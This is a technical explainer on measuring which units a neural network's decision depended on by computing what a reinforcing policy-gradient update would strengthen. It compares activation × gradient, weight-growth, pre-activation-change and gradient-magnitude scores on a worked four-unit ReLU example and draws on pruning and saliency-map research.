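# Measuring which activations a network's decision depends on by what a gradient update would strengthen

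## Activations, gradients and one reinforcing update

People often want to know which of a neural network's many small components a particular decision depended on. One way to find out is to calculate the update that training would make if it rewarded that decision. The update would make the same decision more likely by strengthening some components and weakening others. A researcher can calculate this pattern without applying the update, and can read it as a measure of what the decision depended on. The approach has no settled name and no founding paper, but parts of it appear in work on pruning networks, switching their components on and off, explaining image classifiers and reconstructing what a training run did.

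It is not obvious that the activations a gradient update would strengthen are the ones the network's decision depends on. The update describes how to change the network, but the network made the decision before any change. Showing how much the two sets of activations can differ requires some formal setup.

### Units, activations and a score

Here, a unit is any single internal component that can be scored, such as a neuron, an attention head or a learned feature. An attention head is a component of language models that moves information between positions in a text. A learned feature is a pattern of activity that researchers extract from the network through a separate round of training. A unit's activation is the number it produces on a given input.

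A neuron computes its activation in two steps. First, it multiplies each input by a weight, a number that training can adjust, and adds up the products, usually along with a constant called the bias. This sum is the pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the pre-activation to get the activation. The most common simple choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Neurons with pre-activations of −1 and −100 therefore both pass 0 to later units.

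The running example is a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is the pair (1, 2). Four ReLU units each receive both numbers and have no bias.

| Unit | Incoming weights | Pre-activation | Activation | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |

The network multiplies each activation by its output weight and adds the results. This gives the output score:

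s = 0.2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 + 5 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.1

Suppose the network chooses randomly between two actions, "yes" and "no", and the logistic function turns its score s into the probability of "yes": p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0.1 gives p ≈ 0.525, so the network is only slightly more likely to choose "yes" than "no".

A network with more than two actions computes a score, called a logit, for each one. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The yes-or-no network is the special case in which "no" has a logit fixed at zero. When there are many actions, one becomes more probable when its own logit rises or when another action's logit falls, so a unit can also matter to a choice by lowering the logit of an alternative.

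### The gradient step

The gradient of the score is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the score rises as that weight rises, with all the other weights held still. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the whole list in a single backward sweep. It applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output. For a weight w that carries the number x into a unit with pre-activation z and activation h:

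∂s/∂w = (∂s/∂h) × (∂h/∂z) × x

The middle factor is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative. (At exactly zero the slope does not exist, and software picks a value by convention.)

A gradient step then changes every weight by a small multiple of its entry in the gradient. A network even simpler than the running example has one unit, an input of 1, an incoming weight of 2 and an output weight of 3. Its activation is 2 and its score is 6. The score rises at a rate of 3 per unit of incoming weight and 2 per unit of output weight. A step of size 0.01 moves the weights to 2.03 and 3.02, and the score becomes 6.1306. The estimate from the gradient alone is a rise of 0.01 × (3² + 2²) = 0.13, close to the actual rise of 0.1306. With a step of size 1, both weights become 5 and the score becomes 25, while the gradient estimate is 19. Gradients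 describe small changes, so using them to reason about large ones is extrapolation.

A researcher can take the gradient of any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. Ordinary supervised training uses the gradient of a loss, which measures error, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. For a rewarded decision, the natural quantity is the probability of the decision, and the update increases it.

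### Rewarding a decision

The standard rule for this comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named it REINFORCE. The later literature calls the wider family policy-gradient methods, a policy being the rule that gives each action its probability. Write π(a|x) for the probability of action a on input x, r for the reward and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Then the change in each weight is

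Δw = α × r × ∂ log π(a|x)/∂w

The reward-weighted gradient on the right, without α, is the reinforcement signal. A positive reward makes the chosen action more likely, and a negative reward makes it less likely. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. Dividing by π compensates for the network sampling more probable actions more often and so collecting more updates for them. Williams proved that with one learning rate for all weights, the average update equals α times the gradient of the expected reward. Updates therefore move the network towards higher expected reward on average, although any single update may point in a different direction.

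In the running example, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the score is 1 − p = 0.475 if the network chose "yes" and −p = −0.525 if it chose "no". Backpropagation uses that number to compute the gradient for every weight. Williams covers this case, in which the hidden units are deterministic and only the output is random.

In the original form of REINFORCE, every unit is random, and each one adjusts its weights according to how its own fluctuation coincided with the reward, without using the connections between units. A unit with no connection to the output would therefore still receive an update after a rewarded trial, though its updates would average to zero over many trials. Backpropagation does trace the connections, so a single update can carry information about what a single decision depended on.

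For a chain of decisions, the rule becomes a sum over steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) weights each step's gradient by the reward that arrives from that step onwards. A language model's response is such a chain, with one decision per token (a word or fragment of a word). An analyst therefore has to specify whether "the decision" means one token or the whole response.

### Why the action and the reward have to stay fixed

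Now suppose that the reward is the same whatever the network does, say +1 for "yes" and +1 for "no". Each individual update still changes the weights. With probability 0.525 the network picks "yes" and the push on the score is 0.475, and with probability 0.475 it picks "no" and the push is −0.525. The average is

0.525 × 0.475 − 0.475 × 0.525 = 0

The cancellation does not depend on these numbers. Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the proof in a line. Averaging over actions means weighting each gradient of log π by π, which leaves the plain gradient of π:

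Σ π(a|x) × ∇π(a|x)/π(a|x) = ∇ Σ π(a|x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, and no change of weights can alter that sum.

Practitioners routinely use this fact to subtract a baseline b from the reward, replacing r with r − b, without changing the average update. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. For the average to stay the same, the baseline may depend on the situation but not on the action taken (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

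Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the expected policy gradient as the covariance between the reward and the gradient of the log-probability. A constant has zero covariance with any variable, so on average the network learns only from differences in reward between actions.

The cancellation can fail in current practice. Language-model training often samples responses from a slightly different policy than the one it updates, and corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each update by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the response. Engineers cap these ratios to keep a few huge ones from dominating. If the sampling policy in the running example picks "yes" with probability 0.4, the ratios are about 1.31 for "yes" and 0.79 for "no", and the average push on the score under a constant reward is still zero. Capping the ratio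 at 1.2 changes the average to about −0.021, so a reward that favours neither action now nudges the network towards "no". Han and Hu restore the invariance by estimating the covariance itself.

The average update can miss what a decision depended on because it reflects how rewards differ across the actions the network might have taken. When the rewards don't differ, the average update is zero for every unit, including units the network needed to produce its answer. Individual updates used in practice can have a related problem. Some language-model methods take a group of responses to the same prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. If every response earned a reward of 1, each gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the update strengthens nothing, even though each response depended on some of the network's units.

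So the measure needs a fixed action, the one the network actually took, and a fixed reward of +1 with no baseline. In the running example, with "yes" as the action, the update is

Δw = α × 0.475 × ∂s/∂w

The factor 0.475 is positive and the same for all weights, so it scales the update without changing its pattern, and an analyst can use the gradient of the score directly. A reward of −1 would turn every strengthening into a weakening, so the sign of the reward is part of the definition. The +1 reward is a hypothetical probe, so the decision need not have been a good one.

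The version that averages over actions has a legitimate use. *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, a forum proposal that its author had not implemented, would apply policy gradients to a model's components to find which ones affect the average outcome over many sampled chains of reasoning. The result would describe the model's behaviour across a distribution of attempts, without identifying what any one attempt depended on.

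### Three questions about a unit

"Did the decision depend on this unit?" can mean at least three things.

- **Sensitivity:** would changing the unit's activation change the output?
- **Contribution:** did the activation the unit actually had add to the output, or subtract from it?
- **Reinforcement:** would a rewarding update strengthen the unit?

Sensitivity and contribution can rank inputs in opposite orders, even in very simple functions. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience study, uses the example of sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) with both inputs at zero. At that point, the output changes at a rate of 1 with respect to X₁ and 0 with respect to X₂. But sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1, so the whole output comes from X₂. Both rankings are correct. Sensitivity is a rate (output per unit of input) and contribution is an amount of output, so they have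 different units.

The confusion matters in practice because the most familiar explanation methods, those behind saliency maps, start from plain gradients. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tested two such methods on a regression problem in which three of the inputs had simple linear effects. Both methods assigned each of those inputs a relevance close to one in case after case. These values are a fair measure of the slopes, but they don't show how much each input added to a particular prediction.

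A unit's contribution can only be measured relative to a baseline, such as zero, the unit's average activation or its activation on another input. Ablation makes this choice explicit, because it replaces the activation with the baseline value and measures the change in output. One must also decide whether to consider units singly or together. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares a method that removes one feature at a time with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. On one image, integrated gradients gave high scores to an area of background, while the other method did not. The paper attributes this to the methods' different goals, as removing one feature at a time is meant to describe each feature in isolation and integrated gradients is meant to capture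 the effect of several at once.

Training changes weights rather than units, so "strengthening" a unit can mean two things. It can mean that the update would raise a hypothetical multiplier on the unit's output, set at 1, which activation × gradient measures. It can also mean that the unit's activation is higher when the same input is run again after the update. The two measures may disagree.

A component can also be strengthened without having contributed. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learning systems turn feedback into changes to their parts, gives an example from John Holland's learning classifier systems, developed from the 1970s onward. In these systems, small rules passed reward back to the rules that had activated them, and some rules were strengthened for activating useful ones while adding nothing themselves. The essay regards backpropagation as the correct version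 of the same idea because it soundly turns feedback on the whole network into feedback on each part, which can then be used to improve the network. But an update can be an excellent guide to what should change and still be a poor record of what the network used. The rest of the text covers when sensitivity, contribution and reinforcement give the same answer.

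## Scoring units by what an update would strengthen

Much of this approach's appeal comes from the claim that, in reinforcement learning, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Alex Turner makes this claim about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts trash in a trash can. While the agent does this, its network is probably processing information about the trash and the can, so the update strengthens rules like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". It doesn't strengthen reasoning about the button, because no such reasoning contributed to the behaviour.

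Pope and Turner apply the same idea to people in shard theory, which treats human values as decision-making influences that past rewards built up. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person rewarded by a friend's smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. *Shard Theory*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, predicts more specifically that when a network's circuits (groups of units that together carry out some task) earn reinforcement, they become more likely to activate again on similar inputs.

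The measure reverses the claim by inferring that a decision depended on the units an update would strengthen. The original claim doesn't guarantee this, since a reward could also strengthen components that contributed nothing, as in Holland's classifier systems. Turner edited the essay a few months after publishing it to say that reward does more than reinforce existing computations.

The claim has some indirect support. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) cites earlier findings that when fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) improves a model, it often does so by strengthening circuits the model already has. The paper's own method finds the tokens at which a wrong solution to a maths problem departs from a correct one, identifies the attention heads and neurons that promote the correct solution, and updates only those. Because the method selects these components before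 the update, it can't show that an unrestricted update would have strengthened the same ones.

*Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, a forum proposal, cites a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning makes very sparse changes to a language model's parameters. Sparse changes would be expected if training mostly strengthened or weakened existing circuits, but a sparse update could also build something new in a few places. The post proposes collecting the updates from a whole training run and looking for patterns that recur among them. This would describe the training history but would not score the units behind a particular decision.

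The mathematical case is stronger. Turner's essay has no formula for scoring units, but several follow from the gradient step, and three of them are the same for a common type of unit.

### Four meanings of "strengthen"

A unit has pre-activation z and activation h. Its signed gradient g is the rate at which the score s rises as h rises, and α is the learning rate. As before, we use the gradient of the score in place of the gradient of the log-probability.

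**A multiplier on the unit.** Write m for the hypothetical multiplier on the unit's output, set at 1, so that later units receive m × h instead of h. By the chain rule, the score rises with m at the rate

∂s/∂m = h × g

A unit's multiplier score, also called activation × gradient, is the product of its activation and its gradient. If the unit's output were scaled by a multiplier m, a gradient step on m would turn the unit up if the score is positive and down if it is negative. The multiplier doesn't have to be added to the network, because an ordinary forward and backward pass gives both the activation and the gradient. An attention head outputs a list of numbers, so its multiplier score is the sum of the products over the list.

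**Growth of the outgoing weights.** Real training usually has no such multipliers, but it does change the weights that carry a unit's output onwards. Let uₖ be the weight into later unit k, and dₖ the rate at which the score rises with that later unit's pre-activation. The gradient for uₖ is h × dₖ, so a step changes uₖ by α × h × dₖ. The sum of the squared outgoing weights (their squared norm) then changes by approximately

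2 Σ uₖ × α × h × dₖ = 2α × h × g

The last step holds because the unit affects the score only through these connections, so Σ uₖdₖ = g. The approximation drops a term in α², which is negligible for small steps.

**Growth of the incoming weights.** Let φ′(z) be the slope of the unit's nonlinear function. A step changes the weight on input xⱼ by α × g × φ′(z) × xⱼ, and changes the bias b by α × g × φ′(z). The sum of the squared incoming weights and the squared bias changes by approximately

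2α × g × φ′(z) × (Σ wⱼxⱼ + b) = 2α × g × φ′(z) × z

For a ReLU, φ′(z) × z equals h, because the slope is 1 and both equal z when z is positive, and both are 0 when z is negative. So the change is again 2α × h × g. The equality holds only if the sum includes the bias.

**Change of the pre-activation.** To find how much more strongly the unit would respond to the same input, suppose that the step updates only the incoming weights of its layer. The inputs xⱼ then stay the same and

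Δz = α × (∂s/∂z) × Σ xⱼ²

The sum is the squared length of the input, plus 1 if the unit has a bias. This formula is exact for a step of any size, because z is a linear function of the weights. A positive ReLU activation changes by the same amount, as long as the step doesn't push the pre-activation below zero.

The agreement between incoming and outgoing weights follows from how ReLU units scale. Raising a unit's incoming weights and bias by 1 percent and dividing its outgoing weights by 1.01 leaves the network's output unchanged. A small percentage increase on either side must therefore change the score by the same amount.

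It follows, as Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, that if a ReLU network without biases is trained by following the gradient in infinitely small steps, the difference between a unit's squared incoming weights and its squared outgoing weights never changes. With finite steps, the difference can change. The one-unit network from the previous section has weights 2 and 3, so the squares start at 4 and 9. A step of size 0.01 increases the squares by 0.1209 and 0.1204, close to the 0.12 the formula predicts for both. A step of size 1 makes both weights 5, so the difference between the squares goes from 5 to 0.

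Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues proved a matching result for a single gradient in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020). The sum of parameter × gradient over a unit's incoming weights and bias equals the sum over its outgoing weights. In the one-unit network both sums are 6, which is also the unit's activation × gradient. The theorem covers linear, ReLU and leaky ReLU units (leaky ReLUs shrink negative numbers instead of removing them).

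It does not cover every unit in common use. The neurons of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, use a smooth relative of the ReLU called GELU, defined as GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The outgoing weights still grow in proportion to h × g, since that derivation holds for any nonlinearity. For the incoming weights, though, φ′(z) × z equals h plus an extra term, z² times the standard normal density at z. At z = 4 the extra term adds only about 0.05 percent. But at z = −1 the activation h is −0.159 and φ′(z) × z is 0.083, so the unit is strengthened under one definition and weakened under the other. h and φ′(z) × z have opposite signs for every pre-activation below about −0.75.

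Many newer language models use gated neurons, which compute two pre-activations, apply a nonlinearity to one and multiply the result by the other. In these neurons, the sum of the squared weights that produce the pre-activation without the nonlinearity grows by about 2α × h × g, so the agreement holds for that part of the unit.

### Scores for the four-unit network

In the running example, the input (1, 2) has squared length 1 + 4 = 5. The table gives the actual changes after one gradient step with α = 0.1, including the α² terms that the formulas omit.

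| Unit | Activation × gradient | Predicted growth of squared weights (2α × h × g) | Actual growth, outgoing | Actual growth, incoming | Pre-activation change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.122 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.1025 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 × 5 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1.0 | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.1875 | −0.25 |

All the definitions give the same signs. The update strengthens units 1 and 2, which pushed the score up, and weakens unit 4, which pushed it down. It does not change unit 3. Unit 3 has by far the largest output weight, but it was off, and a small enough change to its weights would not turn it on.

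Which unit ranks first depends on the definition. Activation × gradient scores unit 1 slightly higher than unit 2, but the update raises unit 2's pre-activation five times as much as unit 1's. Unit 2's activation doubles from 0.5 to 1, while unit 1's rises from 3 to 3.1.

A unit's own activation affects the pre-activation change only through whether the ReLU is on. Every unit in the layer receives the same input, so the squared length of that input is the same for all of them, and they differ only in their signed gradients. Within a layer, ranking active ReLU units by how much more strongly they would respond is therefore the same as ranking them by sensitivity. The other three definitions include the activation, so they also reflect contribution, which is a reason to prefer them for finding out what a decision used.

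The pre-activation change also scales with the squared length of a layer's input, which affects comparisons between layers. For the same gradient, a layer whose inputs are ten times as long gets changes a hundred times as large. Rescaling a unit's weights as described above also alters its pre-activation change but not its activation × gradient.

Which unit's incoming weights grow more depends on the step size. At α = 0.1, the squared incoming weights of unit 2 grow more than those of unit 1 (0.15 against 0.122), although the formula predicts the opposite order. At α = 0.01, the order matches the prediction, with growth of 0.0105 for unit 2 and 0.01202 for unit 1. The equality between the definitions holds only for small steps, and 0.1 is not small for this network, where the full update raises the score from 0.1 to 2.075 and the probability of "yes" from 0.525 to about 0.89.

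The multiplier scores also add up to 0.6 + 0.5 + 0 − 1.0 = 0.1, which is the network's score. In a deeper ReLU network without biases, the scores in each hidden layer also add up to the output, so one can read them as shares of it. If the network has biases, the sum is no longer exact.

### Calculating the scores for a real decision

For a trained network, the calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many units there are.

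1. Fix the input and the action the network took, whether that is one token or a whole response.
2. Choose the quantity that the hypothetical reward would raise. The standard choice is the log-probability of the action.
3. Run the network on the input and record every unit's activation, separately for each token position.
4. Backpropagate from the chosen quantity to get the signed gradient for each recorded activation. No weights change at this stage.
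5. Multiply each activation by its gradient and keep the sign. Positive products mark units that the update would turn up.
6. To get pre-activation changes as well, multiply each pre-activation's gradient by the learning rate and the squared length of the layer's input, adding 1 to the squared length if the layer has a bias.
7. As a check, copy the network, apply a small plain gradient step to the copy and run the same input again. Halving the step should roughly halve every change.

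The check in the last step can give different numbers from the formula for pre-activation changes even without an error. In a network with several layers, a full update also changes the earlier layers, so a unit's inputs change along with its weights. This doesn't happen in the four-unit network because it has only one hidden layer.

The choice of quantity in step 2 matters when there are more than two actions. The gradient of the log-probability compares the chosen action's logit with the probability-weighted average of all the logits. A unit that raises every logit equally scores zero, as it should, because it can't affect the choice. When the chosen action's probability is close to 1, all the scores shrink towards zero, and the difference between two logits may be more useful.

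The gradient of a whole response's log-probability can be computed without any special method, because that log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and the tokens are fixed once the model has written them. *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients* averages over reasoning that the model might have produced, so the problem of taking gradients through randomly sampled tokens does arise there.

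An analyst can also score units by contrasting actions. A post on OpenAI's alignment research blog describes taking several completions of the same text, some that show a behaviour and some that don't, and subtracting the average attribution in the second group from that in the first. If the attribution is activation × gradient on the log-probability, the difference is the push that a unit's multiplier would get from a reward of +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. Units that help to produce any fluent answer tend to cancel out, which helps to isolate what distinguishes the behaviour but also removes units that the model needed in both cases. The researchers treat the difference as a proxy for causal relevance and test it separately by changing the activations and grading what the model then writes.

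### Optimizers and shared weights

The derivations assume a plain gradient step, but most large models are trained with Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which adjusts the step size for each weight. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It corrects both averages for starting at zero, so on the first step they equal the current gradient and its square. A gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.2/√0.04 = 1, and a gradient of −7 becomes −1. So if the first step uses a single input, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate, and the sign of its gradient determines only the direction.

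In the four-unit network with α = 0.1, this has a large effect:

| Unit | Growth of squared outgoing weight | Growth of squared incoming weights | Pre-activation change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.3 |

Unit 2 now scores higher by its outgoing weights, unit 1 scores higher by its incoming weights, and the pre-activation changes are equal. The balance between incoming and outgoing weights holds for the gradient, but Adam's update isn't proportional to the gradient. On later steps, Adam's running averages also include gradients from earlier batches, so the change in a weight partly reflects other decisions.

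One should use the plain gradient to find out what a decision depended on, since the optimizer's history has nothing to do with the decision. Finding out what a training run did to a network requires the steps that the optimizer took.

Shared weights cause a different problem. A language model applies the same weights at every token position, so an update that comes from one position changes the unit everywhere. For an update that comes from position i, the pre-activation at position k changes by

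Δzₖ = α × (∂s/∂zᵢ) × (xᵢ · xₖ)

where xᵢ · xₖ is the dot product of the two inputs, the sum of the products of their matching entries. When i and k are the same position, this is the earlier formula with the squared length.

Suppose the four-unit network processes two tokens, with inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), and that the decision uses only the units' activations on the first token. The update changes the incoming weights of unit 2 from (0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0.2). Its pre-activation on the first token rises by 0.5, as before. On the second token it rises from 1 to 1.4, although the unit's activation there did not affect the decision. If the second token's input were (1, −2), the pre-activation would instead fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

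Anyone who runs the update and then looks for larger activations will therefore find units strengthened at positions that didn't matter. Multiplier scores avoid this if each unit has a separate multiplier at each position. In the example, unit 2 scores zero on the second token because its gradient there is zero. If a unit had a single multiplier for all positions, its score would be the sum of its scores at each position, so a unit that helped at one token and hurt at another could score near zero.

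The same spillover happens between different inputs, where it makes training useful. *Shard Theory* predicts this spillover when it says that reinforced circuits will activate again on similar inputs. The larger the dot product between two inputs, the more an update on one carries over to the other.

### Multipliers in pruning

Researchers were calculating activation × gradient long before anyone connected it with reward. *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1988) describes a way to remove unnecessary units from trained networks. It defines a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every unit, so the paper gives each unit a multiplier, called its attentional strength, which is 0 when the unit is absent and 1 when it is present. It then estimates relevance as the negative of the derivative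 of the error with respect to this multiplier, evaluated at 1. If the error is the negative log-probability of the action taken, this estimate is the multiplier score.

They trained the network on the squared error but calculated relevance from the absolute error. The derivative of the squared error goes to zero as the network's outputs approach their targets, which makes every unit in a well-trained network look irrelevant. The slope of the absolute error doesn't shrink in this way. The log-probability has the same problem here, and using the score or a difference of logits instead solves it.

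*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) puts the multipliers on individual weights instead of units, so the derivative for each multiplier is the weight times its gradient. Before training starts, SNIP calculates these products on one batch of data and removes the weights whose products have the smallest absolute values. The scores estimate which connections would affect the loss most if their multipliers changed. Because the network is still untrained, they can't describe what a trained network uses.

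Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied multipliers to attention heads. They calculated each head's derivative on every example, took the absolute value and then averaged. They could remove the lowest-scoring heads, about 20 percent of those in a translation model and 40 percent of those in BERT (a language model from Google), without a noticeable loss of performance.

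Absolute values suit pruning because they keep a head's positive and negative scores on different examples from canceling when averaged. But they discard the sign, which distinguishes units an update would strengthen from units it would weaken. In the four-unit network, an absolute score would rank unit 4 first with 1.0, even though a reward for "yes" would weaken it. Explaining a single decision requires no averaging across examples, so the sign can be kept.

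*Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients* describes a more recent version that puts the multipliers on connections between components. A gate on each connection determines whether the analyst includes it. The proposed score averages the gradient over gate settings from 0 (connection removed) to 1 (connection kept), instead of using only the gradient at the network's actual setting. It therefore no longer measures the effect of one small update.

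Other recent work uses update calculations to answer questions about learning. In *Intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire plans to use interpretable parts of a model to predict what it would learn from a given piece of training data, and then intervene in the training. In *Measure gradients, not activations!*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for neurons in reinforcement-learning agents that have lost the ability to adapt. They replace a score based on activations with one based on gradients, because they care more about whether a neuron can still learn than about how active it is. A neuron could score poorly on this test and still contribute a lot to the agent's current decisions.

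### Learning the multipliers

A single gradient step gives each multiplier a small push. One can also keep going and train the multipliers while leaving all the weights as they are. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 models. They put a learned number c on the activation vector at each chosen layer and token position, and replaced the vector h with

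h × (1 + βc)

Here β sets the direction of the intervention. With β = 1 the change should make the model prefer the correct answer (in one example, "Italy") to a wrong one ("France"), and with β = −1 it should do the opposite. The training objective rewards success in both directions. It also penalises changes to the model's probabilities in general, so that unrelated tokens stay about as likely as before, and it penalises the total size of the learned numbers, so that most stay close to zero.

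At the start, every c is zero and the model is unchanged, so the penalty on changed probabilities has zero gradient. Whichever answer already has the higher logit, one of the two directions fails, and the failing term pushes each c in proportion to the activation vector times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Before the size penalty takes effect, the first plain gradient step is therefore the multiplier score for that difference, averaged over the training prompts.

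In the four-unit network, the score is linear in the multipliers, so each further step on the score would repeat the first. In a deep network, the gradients change as the multipliers move, so later steps can account for how changes at different places interact, while the size penalty pulls the less useful multipliers back towards zero.

Stoehr and colleagues tested this on two artificial tasks: naming a country's capital after a prompt that states the wrong city, and naming who received an object, as in "When Anne met with Tom, Anne gave the book to". In this example, the learned multipliers in GPT-2 XL turned up the activations at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 and turned down those at "Anne".

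Steering vectors, the comparison method, add a learned vector at each location and can change an activation's direction as well as its size. Across many settings of the penalties, the two methods offered similar trade-offs between flipping the answer and leaving other tokens alone. Activation scaling made up about 85 percent of the best trade-offs between flipping the answer and changing few parameters. Part of that advantage is built into the comparison, because scaling has one parameter per location and a steering vector has hundreds or more. For one 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, scaling has 912 parameters in total and steering vectors have 1,459,200.

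Scaling did much worse than steering vectors in a comparison on the capitals task that used the same penalty settings for both methods. On a scale where 0 means the intervention always flips the answer, scaling reached −0.99 on the training prompts and −1.57 on test prompts, while steering vectors reached −0.06 and −0.12. A version of scaling that calculates each multiplier from the activation closed most of the gap, with −0.11 and −0.30. Fixed multipliers evidently identify many relevant locations, but applying them there does not always control the answer.

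The steering vectors also provided some evidence that size is worth measuring. Across five training runs, the directions varied, but the locations that changed most in size were nearly the same. The rank correlation between runs was 0.979 for changes in size and 0.350 for changes in direction. The locations with large changes in size were also similar to those that activation scaling picked out.

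Even so, a large learned multiplier is weaker evidence about a past decision than it may appear. Stoehr and colleagues point out that interventions at other locations may work equally well, so a successful one doesn't establish where the model normally performs the computation. Training also favours locations where a small change has a large effect, which may not be the ones that contributed most to the original answer.

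## Scoring units by the size of the gradient

Gradient magnitude is the absolute value of the rate at which the output score changes with a unit's activation. Analysts can use it to find where a small change would move the output most, regardless of how much each unit contributed to the original answer. It requires no reference activation for comparison, and one backward pass scores every unit in the network.

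### From pixels to units

The approach became popular as a way to explain image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for a class. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is approximately linear near a given image, and the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels act as the weights. A saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

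Simonyan and colleagues expected those pixels to lie on the object, so they used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. They took the most and least salient pixels as samples of object and background, and a segmentation program used colour to extend the object region. The method had an error rate of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, but their network had learned only from image labels, without object locations. The maps clearly contain information about where the object is, but it is harder to establish whether they show what the classifier relied on.

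The method extends easily to internal units, because backpropagation computes the derivative for every hidden activation on its way back to the pixels. But unlike pixels, which share a brightness scale, hidden units have no common scale, so "the smallest change" does not mean the same thing for each of them. In the four-unit network, dividing unit 1's incoming weights by 100 and multiplying its output weight by 100 would leave every output unchanged but would raise unit 1's gradient magnitude from 0.2 to 20, moving it from last place to first.

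### Where magnitude and update scores disagree

The four units feed directly into the output, so each unit's gradient is its output weight. The table compares the magnitudes of these gradients with two of the update scores from the previous section.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient magnitude at the activation | Gradient magnitude at the pre-activation | Activation × gradient | Pre-activation change (α = 0.1) |
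|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.25 |

Unit 3 has by far the largest gradient magnitude, although it was off and a rewarding update would leave it unchanged. Its gradient of 5 correctly measures how much the score would change if the unit's activation changed. If an analyst set that activation to 0.1, the score would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and the probability of "yes" from 0.525 to about 0.65. The same change to any other unit would have a smaller effect.

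But a small adjustment to the inputs or incoming weights can't produce that change. Unit 3's pre-activation is −1, so the first input would have to fall from 1 to below 0 before the unit became active. The slope of the ReLU is zero there, so the gradient at the pre-activation gives unit 3 a score of zero. An analyst who plans to write values directly into activations should measure the gradient after the nonlinearity, while one who wants to know about small changes to the inputs or incoming weights should measure it before.

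With smoother functions, the two measurements differ by degree. If unit 3 used GELU, its slope at −1 would be about −0.083, so its gradient would be 5 at the activation and about −0.42 at the pre-activation. The sign flips because GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and at −1 a small increase in the pre-activation lowers the activation.

Unit 4's score differs from its update score because the size of the gradient leaves out the sign. Its gradient has a magnitude of 0.5, which ranks it above unit 1 even though the update would weaken it. Dropping the sign matters less for pixels, where the sign only shows whether making the pixel brighter or darker would raise the score. For a ReLU unit, whose activation is never negative, the sign shows whether the activation counts for or against the decision.

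Because the score ignores the activation, unit 1 ranks last by gradient magnitude even though it made the largest positive contribution, with a small weight multiplying a large activation. Restoring the gradient's sign doesn't fix this. Multiplying the gradient by the activation does, but the score then becomes activation × gradient, which measures something else.

Magnitude and update scores agree in one case, a plain gradient step on one layer for one input. The step changes the pre-activations in proportion to their gradients, so the absolute changes in the table are exactly half the gradient magnitudes at the pre-activation. A score that defines "strengthened" as "responds more to the same input" and ignores the sign is therefore equivalent to gradient magnitude.

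### Is sensitivity the wrong question?

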